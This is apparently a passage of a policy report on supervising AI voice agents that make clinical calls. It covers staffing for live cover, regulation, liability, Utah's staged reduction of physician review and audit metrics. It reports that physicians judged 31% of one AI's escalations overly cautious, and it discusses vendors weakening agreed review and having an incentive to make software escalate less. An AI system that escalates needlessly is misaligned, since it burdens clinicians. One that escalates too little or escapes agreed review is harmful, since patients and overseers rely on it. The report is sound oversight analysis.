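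Telemarketing rules limit how often dialling software may reach people when no salesperson is free, which ties the speed of dialling to the number of staff. Under the FCC's rule, a call counts as abandoned if no live salesperson is on the line within two seconds of the person's greeting. Telemarketers may abandon no more than 3% of answered calls in a campaign, measured over 30 days.

Suppose a telemarketer reached people as fast as the example hospital, with 125 answering every minute and talking for four minutes each. The telemarketer would have to connect at least 97% of them, or about 121 a minute, to a salesperson within two seconds. That would keep 485 salespeople on the phone at once (121.25 × 4). A telemarketer with half as many staff would have to dial about half as fast.

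This limit doesn't apply to ordinary clinical calls, such as appointment reminders and symptom checks, because they aren't telemarketing. Even in telemarketing, an artificial voice can satisfy the rule if the person has given written consent and the message starts within two seconds. The rule also covers only the start of the call, but a patient may need a nurse later in it.

The same idea would still be useful for transfers. If a hospital allowed no more than 3% of transferred patients to wait for a nurse, the seven-nurse team described earlier would exceed that limit at the August transfer rate, with 5.5% waiting. An eight-nurse team would meet it, with 2% waiting.

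### Who owns the risk in the NHS

In the UK, software that its maker intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment is generally a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. As in the United States, the software's purpose matters more than whether it uses speech. Software that only makes reminder calls would normally fall outside these rules, but software that uses a call to decide whether a patient needs an eye examination would probably be covered.

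The NHS adds two clinical safety standards for health software in England: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each manufacturer or user organisation has to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how serious they are, reduce them, and record its reasons in a safety case. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, oversees this work.

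Neither standard requires a clinician to listen live, but a hospital that follows DCB0160 properly has to consider whether one should. One obvious hazard is that a patient reports chest pain and no nurse answers the transferred call. The hospital could reduce this risk with more nurses, slower dialling or pre-approved emergency advice, and would have to show why the remaining risk was acceptable. This approach is more flexible than a fixed ratio, but it depends heavily on how good the hospital's own estimates are.

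### Can a nurse delegate a call to software?

Professional rules on delegation assume that a human will do the task. The UK Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires nurses to delegate only what the other person is competent to do, make sure that person has adequate supervision, and confirm that the result meets the required standard. US guidelines from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and the American Nurses Association also require appropriate supervision, and they bar nurses from delegating tasks that need nursing judgement.

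A nurse can't delegate to software in quite this sense, because it has no licence, can't refuse a task and isn't accountable to an employer. But the rules are still a helpful guide. Reading out approved instructions before a colonoscopy needs little judgement compared with deciding whether "a bit tight across the front" is an emergency. A nurse can't properly supervise 500 such conversations alone, and has good professional reasons to object if asked to.

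The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on responsible use of AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up governance, tell patients about the use of AI where appropriate, monitor quality, report safety events and train staff, but leaves the details to each organisation. A hospital could use the guidance to justify regular audits of unescalated calls, but it doesn't make live supervision a general requirement.

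### If the patient comes to harm

None of these rules fully settles who is liable when a supervised call harms a patient. Courts usually judge a clinician's negligence by what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same circumstances. A nurse who sees a warning about chest pain and ignores it has a weak defense. If the warning never appeared, or appeared among 500 others, the patient has a stronger case against the hospital for its staffing or the developer for its design. Courts have decided few cases about voice agents so far, so a court could divide responsibility differently.

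Professional bodies tend to hold the clinician responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards that license physicians, advised in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. That is reasonable when the physician sees each recommendation and can reject it, but less so for a nurse whose employer chose the software and who would hear nine of 4,600 calls.

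Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for a fault in the model, which a hospital can hardly inspect, but less so for a hospital's decision to make 500 calls at once with two nurses on duty.

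The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective software can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient still has to show a defect, harm and a causal link, although courts can presume some of these when the technology makes them too difficult to prove.

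Records can also be used against the people who sign them, as the dispute over Cigna's PxDx process shows. A nurse would be safer recording which calls they heard, which transfers they took and when they could have stopped the dialling, instead of signing that they "supervised" 4,600 calls.

### The missing numbers

The table shows what the main rules require for an automated clinical call.

| Rule | Clinician who can intervene during the call | Review of each message | Way to reach a human | Position in December 2026 |
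|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone must be able to intervene or stop a high-risk system, but not necessarily a clinician | No | No | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA guidance on decision support | No | No, but a professional's ability to check the reasons is a condition of the exemption | No | Current and non-binding |
| California AB 3030 | No | Optional, and removes the disclosure duties | Yes, by instructions to the patient | In force |
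| State laws on professional titles | No | No | No | Passed in 2025 |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | No | No | No | Issued in 2024; courts may disagree with it |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Only if the hospital's safety case relies on it | Only if the safety case relies on it | Only if the safety case relies on it | Long-standing requirement in England |
| Nursing rules on delegation | Supervision suited to the task | No | No | Written for delegation to people |
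| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | No | No | No | Voluntary, from 2025 |

None of these rules sets a maximum number of calls per supervisor or a maximum time for a patient to reach a clinician. The closest is the two-second limit for telemarketers, which doesn't cover these calls. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for certain biometric identification systems, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Utah's programme for automated prescription renewals sets the number of early cases that doctors must check.

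Regulators can limit how many patients a clinician covers at once. California limits how many patients a hospital nurse may have on each type of ward. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays an anaesthesiologist for "medical direction" of no more than four operations at once, and the anaesthesiologist must stay available for emergencies. Staying within a legal limit doesn't prove that care is safe, because in the anaesthesia study described earlier, outcomes were worse when anaesthesiologists covered more operations at once, even within the limit of four.

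The example hospital could schedule either seven nurses or two for 500 simultaneous calls without breaking any numerical limit in these rules. If a patient was harmed while waiting, a court or regulator could still decide that scheduling only two was negligent.

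## How should a service decide how much live cover to keep?

The law leaves each hospital to choose its level of live cover, meaning the clinicians who listen to calls or stay free to take them over. People disagree about the right level partly because some compare an automated call with no call, while others compare it with a call from a nurse.

### Three views of the clinician's role

Companies that sell or use these systems usually compare them with getting no help. In KFF Health News' *Call Centers Replaced Many Doctors’ Receptionists*, business leaders describe patients stuck with long waits and harried workers who have little power to help. Amy McCarthy, chief nursing officer at Hippocratic AI, says nurses have never had enough time in a shift to reach every patient the way they want to. The company's Nurse Co-Pilot lets a nurse start each automated call from the patient's record and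 review the result. Even at one minute per patient, starting and reviewing the example hospital's 4,600 connected calls would take about 77 hours of nursing time.

This argument is strong when nobody would otherwise have called, provided the call does more good than harm.

Nurses' organisations base their position on the judgement that a nurse brings to the conversation. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, wants human health workers to be "in command of patient care decisions". Bonnie Castillo, writing as its executive director, argued that patients are unique and that health care consists of non-routine situations. The union doesn't reject AI outright, as Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* points out. A 2026 American Nurses Association report holds that AI must support nursing judgement and that nurses remain the final accountable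 decision-makers, according to Pennic's (2026) *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*.

The nurses are right that a hospital can't tell in advance which calls will be routine. Even in the AMIE study, where patients were carefully screened, two raised problems that their records had not predicted. But nurses on the phone don't always have time to use their judgement. One at a Kaiser Permanente call centre told KFF Health News that she takes call after call from an open queue, with an unwritten limit of 12 minutes each. The nurses' argument is most persuasive when software would replace a nurse's call.

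Some legal and policy scholars doubt that adding a human supervisor helps at all. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

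In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that a human can be included for reasons besides correcting errors, such as treating people with dignity or taking the blame. They want lawmakers to decide which of these purposes the human should serve and to give the human what that role requires.

Calling nurses the "final accountable decision-makers" for 500 simultaneous calls would create the problem Green describes. Green's criticism applies less to a nurse who answers transferred patients within seconds, because that work is useful even if the nurse never corrects the software. For clinicians who listen in on calls, a service can gather the evidence Green asks for by including simulated emergencies among the calls.

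### What to do with an hour of a nurse's time

In one hour, a nurse can listen to 15 four-minute calls or take six 10-minute transfers. At Hippocratic AI's August rate of 0.26%, six transfers come from about 2,300 calls. Which is the better use of the hour depends on four quantities:

- *b* is the benefit of a call.
- *e* is the share of calls with a harmful error that the software doesn't escalate.
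- *H* is the harm each of these errors does, in the same unit as *b*.
- *d* is the share of that harm a listener would prevent.

Watching is better when:

15(*b* − *e*(1 − *d*)*H*) > 2,300(*b* − *eH*)

If the listener prevents all of the harm, *d* is 1 and the left side is 15*b*. The condition becomes 2,300*eH* > 2,285*b*, so watching is better only if *eH* is more than about 99.3% of *b*, which means errors would have to cancel nearly all the benefit of an average unwatched call.

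The table assumes that one call in 1,000 contains a harmful error that the software doesn't escalate.

| Harm of each error | Expected harm per unwatched call | Net benefit of 2,300 unwatched calls | 15 watched calls, all harm prevented | 15 watched calls, half prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times *b* | 0.1*b* | 2,070*b* | 15*b* | 14.3*b* |
| 995 times *b* | 0.995*b* | 11.5*b* | 15*b* | 7.5*b* |
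| 2,000 times *b* | 2*b* | −2,300*b* | 15*b* | 0 |

In the first row, taking transfers is far better, and would be even with a more attentive listener. In the last row, unwatched calls do more harm than good, so the hospital shouldn't make them. The second row is in the narrow range where unwatched calls are barely worth making and watching can be the better choice. For a long list, the decision depends mostly on whether the call would be worth making if nobody listened. If it clearly would, the nurse should take transfers.

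A figure of 2,300 is too high because it leaves standby nurses no free time. The next table uses the earlier staffing estimates, in which about 95% of transferred patients reach a nurse without waiting.

| Nurses on standby | Transfer rate | Unwatched calls per nurse per hour | Watching wins if expected harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.26% | 1,071 | 98.6% of *b* |
| 23 | 1.22% | 326 | 95.4% of *b* |
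| 1 | 0.26% | 120 | 87.5% of *b* |
| 1 | 1.22% | 30 | 50% of *b* |

The answer barely changes for a large team. But a small clinic with one nurse and software that often transfers patients can still make half as many calls if the nurse watches every one, so watching is a realistic option there.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes there are always more patients to call. If a list produces only 60 connected calls, a nurse can listen to all of them in four hours without taking a call away from any other patient. But the nurse could instead spend those four hours phoning the 60 patients. Listening in makes more sense if the software offers something the nurse can't, such as fluent Turkish, or if the hospital is testing the software before using it on a longer list.

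Listening to early calls also helps the hospital check its estimates of *e* and *H*. Suppose a new programme has a 10% chance of doing net harm equal to *b* on every call. If listening to the first 100 calls reveals the problem, the hospital avoids harm on the other 4,500, so the listening is worth 450*b* on average (10% of 4,500*b*). This works only for problems common enough to appear in 100 calls.

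Errors can also come in clusters. The formula gives the same result whether 150 wrong instructions are spread over a year or all go out in 20 minutes, but the second case may overwhelm the nurses who have to ring everyone back. Calling in waves protects against this much better than listening does. One nurse hears about nine calls before the example list is finished, so she has only a 37% chance of coming across a fault that affects 5% of calls.

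An average can hide harm to particular patients. Suppose the expected harm is 0.1*b* for 90% of patients but 2*b* for the other 10%, perhaps because the software often misunderstands their accents. The average is 0.29*b*, which looks safe, yet the programme would harm the 460 people in the smaller group more than it helped them. The hospital should estimate benefit and harm separately for groups like this. If the software can't call them safely, staff should do so, because leaving them off the list would deny them the call.

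Patients may also reasonably object to a risk that the hospital considers worthwhile, since they didn't ask for the automated call. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argues that patients should understand when AI is in use and how physicians oversee it. The software can say at the start that no clinician is listening and explain how to reach one, and the hospital can offer a letter or a call from staff to anyone who declines the automated call.

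### Four tasks, four levels of cover

Singh and colleagues distinguish operational actions, such as scheduling and outreach, from clinical actions, such as starting a medicine or changing its dose. Operational actions affect health mainly by determining whether and when clinical ones happen. The distinction is a good first way to sort calls, but a single call can involve both kinds of action. A patient confirming an appointment may mention chest pain, and booking the last same-day appointment for one patient affects how soon others can be seen.

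The hospital should therefore also ask how much harm a wrong answer could do and how long staff would have to correct it. Utah follows a similar principle in its AI pilots. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Task | Before the call | During the call | After the call |
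|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Check the date, place and patient against the booking system | No listener and no nurse reserved for these calls; staff take questions | Audit a small random sample |
| Normal test result | Check every result against the patient's record; a clinician approves the message | No listener; a nurse rings back patients with symptoms or worries, at once if urgent | Audit a sample and send the result in writing |
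| Check after surgery | A clinician approves the questions and danger signs | Standby nurses throughout; a listener for the first calls | Ring patients who didn't finish; audit calls that the software did not escalate |
| Change of medicine | A clinician approves the change for each patient | A nurse or pharmacist makes high-risk calls; standby nurses cover the rest | Check that the patient understood |

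**Appointment reminders** need the least cover because most mistakes are easy to correct and a nurse would gain little by listening. All these calls still need a route to a human and approved wording for emergencies. KFF Health News reports that the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences began with an even narrower task, using software only to handle cancellations after its call centre had closed. The university later extended this to the whole day.

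**Normal results** sound almost as routine, but telling a patient that an abnormal result is normal could delay treatment for months. Someone listening to the call wouldn't notice the mistake, so the hospital should put most of its effort into checking results before the calls. An audit should compare the message with the original result as well as with the transcript.

**Checks after surgery** need nurses who are available immediately. The number of nurses depends on the operation and how recent it was. If a small group of patients is at especially high risk, a nurse should either listen to their automated calls or, usually better, call them personally.

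**Medication changes** need a clinician's approval before the patient is told about them. The software can ask about side effects, collect blood pressure readings and pass the answers to the clinician, who decides. For a simple change, it can then read out the approved instruction and ask the patient to repeat it. For insulin or a blood thinner, a nurse or pharmacist should talk to the patient instead, because a misheard dose can do serious harm.

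A hospital that runs several of these programmes can share one team of standby nurses between them. It should still approve each task separately, because a year of accurate reminders doesn't show that the software can recognise an infected wound.

### How Utah reduces human review

Utah has published detailed rules for reducing human review in stages. Its first health pilot lets an AI system made by Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients use a website instead of the telephone, and the system can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The state has since approved other pilots, including one with Legion Health for psychiatric medicines and "care pathway" pilots in which AI can recommend new treatment for a narrow set of conditions.

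The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's original stages. The figures for Legion and the care pathway pilots come from the same office.

| Pilot | Physicians review before the prescription goes out | Physicians review afterwards | Long-term review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
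| Legion Health | First 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98% | Next 1,000 requests; agreement must exceed 99% | Random sample each month |
| Care pathway pilots | Every prescription, by two physicians; at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases | Weekly | At least 10% each month |

A hard stop is a condition that forces the software to hand over to a human. Legion's hard stops include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy and severe side effects.

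Doctronic's agreement called for tracking how often physicians agreed with the AI, but its description of the stages gave no minimum rate. It also counted cases for all medicines together. With 191 medicines on the list, 250 cases would average little more than one each, so the system could have advanced to the next stage with almost no record for some of them. Utah later changed the rule so that each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to the next stage. A hospital could likewise require a separate record for each language and type of operation.

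Five months of results came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physician wanted more information on the other 9%, so a second physician reviewed them. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of all cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

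The choice between 91% and 97% matters because only 97% would pass the care pathway pilots' 95% threshold, though neither would meet Legion's 98%. Sending only the disagreements to a second physician can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the agreements, in case the first physician approved too readily. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, but the state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another, which is encouraging, although two physicians can miss the same problem.

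A high agreement rate can also hide missed escalations. If only 2% of patients need escalation, software that clears every patient is still right 98% of the time. The hospital therefore needs a separate limit on missed escalations, much as the care pathway pilots allow no missed hard stops. The American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone do not show that Doctronic's system is safe to work independently.

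Finding no errors in 250 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, or 55 of the example hospital's 4,600 connected calls. After 1,250 cases without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.24%, or 11 calls.

### Objections to the Utah pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In April, it asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The pilot continued, and the AI office set up a working group with the board.

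The state's reply addresses the risk during the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to what comes later. The two sides also disagree about what a renewal is. A physician who checks the AI's decision is enough if a renewal is a routine task, but if it is a chance to notice that a patient's condition has changed, the reviewer also needs to know what the AI failed to ask. A hospital should decide which of these its follow-up calls are before it measures agreement.

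According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. The office used Doctronic's analyses to rate the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

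That order protects patients, but it makes the break-even calculation harder, because the hospital can't work out how much harm the benefit would outweigh without knowing *b*. It should start measuring benefit during the first stage, even if it only checks whether patients who got a call kept more appointments than similar patients who didn't.

Stages can also become less strict in practice than agreed. The January agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases at that stage. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without the same scrutiny.

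Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and the office must decide whether to extend it. That month, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### Stages for a calling programme

A physician can hold back a prescription until they have checked it, but nobody can take back what a patient has already heard on a call, so a calling programme needs different early stages. Poursoltan and colleagues describe silent deployment, in which AI runs in the background and staff record its output without acting on it. A hospital could run the escalation software on recordings of nurses' calls and see which patients it would have passed to a clinician. This tests how well the software recognises danger in an answer, but not whether it would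 have asked the right question.

For the check after surgery, the next stages might be:

1. A clinician listens live to the first 250 calls and can take over. This takes about 17 hours.
2. Standby nurses take transfers while clinicians listen to recordings of the next 1,000 calls on the same day. The listening takes about 67 hours.
3. Standby nurses stay in place, and clinicians audit a random tenth of the calls that the software did not escalate.

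The hospital should decide before the first call what the software must achieve to advance to the next stage. For example, it might allow no missed emergencies and set a limit on smaller errors. Utah's office says that a system that misses a benchmark does not advance, which is a good rule for hospitals too. If hospitals kept adding calls until the average looked acceptable, almost any system would eventually pass.

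Some patients will always need a person, however good the software becomes, so many checks after surgery will always need someone on standby. The third stage is therefore not a step towards having no nurses.

The hospital should also write down what brings closer supervision back:

- **A missed emergency or serious harm:** pause the programme and return to live listening when it restarts.
- **A new model or a major change to the script:** repeat the first stage, perhaps with fewer calls if the change is small.
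- **A new language, type of patient or purpose:** start again for that group while the others continue.
- **More missed escalations than the limit allows:** audit more calls and narrow what the software may handle.
- **Patients waiting too long for a nurse:** slow the dialling until the nurses catch up.

Utah's care pathway pilots have a strict version of the first rule. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and physicians must go back to reviewing everything.

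A hospital can return to full supervision only if it still has the staff. With five nurses each listening to one call at a time, it could complete 75 calls an hour, so the 4,600 connected calls would take 61 hours instead of 37 minutes. Patients who can't wait that long would need another kind of contact, and the hospital should plan for this before it reassigns the nurses who used to make the calls.

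### What to measure

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend tracking missed and delayed escalations, how long corrections take and how much follow-up work remains for staff. For patient calls, it also helps to measure how long people wait for a human.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Patients who needed a human, per 1,000 randomly audited calls that the software did not escalate | Counting complaints |
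| Delayed escalations | Time from the first sign of danger to the software's decision to escalate | Counting every escalation as a success |
| Time to a human | Time from that decision until a human speaks to the patient, including the longest waits and patients who hang up | Reporting only the average for answered transfers |
| Time to correction | Time from the error until the patient has the right information or care | Stopping the clock when staff discover the error |
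| Remaining staff work | All hours spent on standby, transfers, reviews, audits and call-backs, per 100 completed calls | Counting only the hours spent talking to patients |

Suppose a patient mentions a tight chest one minute into a call, the software starts a transfer at three minutes, and a nurse answers at five. The patient has waited four minutes for help, but a report that counts only the time after the transfer began would show a wait of two minutes.

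The hospital should look at these measures separately for each task, language and time of day. Transfers might take 30 seconds on weekday mornings and ten minutes during the nurses' lunch break, and a weekly average could hide the difference.

Auditors also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted hospital quality measures from patient records. The human reviewers were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. A second clinician should therefore check any disagreement before the hospital counts it as the software's error.

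For the example list, seven nurses on standby for 37 minutes is a little over four hours of work. Reviewing the 23 cases left for later takes about four hours, and auditing a tenth of the unescalated calls takes about 30. The total is about 39 hours, not counting call-backs to patients who didn't finish. Nurses would need 307 hours to hold all 4,600 conversations. Most of the 39 hours is auditing, which managers may be tempted to cut because no patient is waiting for it.

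Managers may want to reward a supplier for reducing transfers, but a supplier that earns more when fewer patients reach a nurse has a reason to make the software less likely to transfer them. Utah's office requires companies to treat escalation as the system working correctly, and says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. A hospital can put the same condition in its contract.
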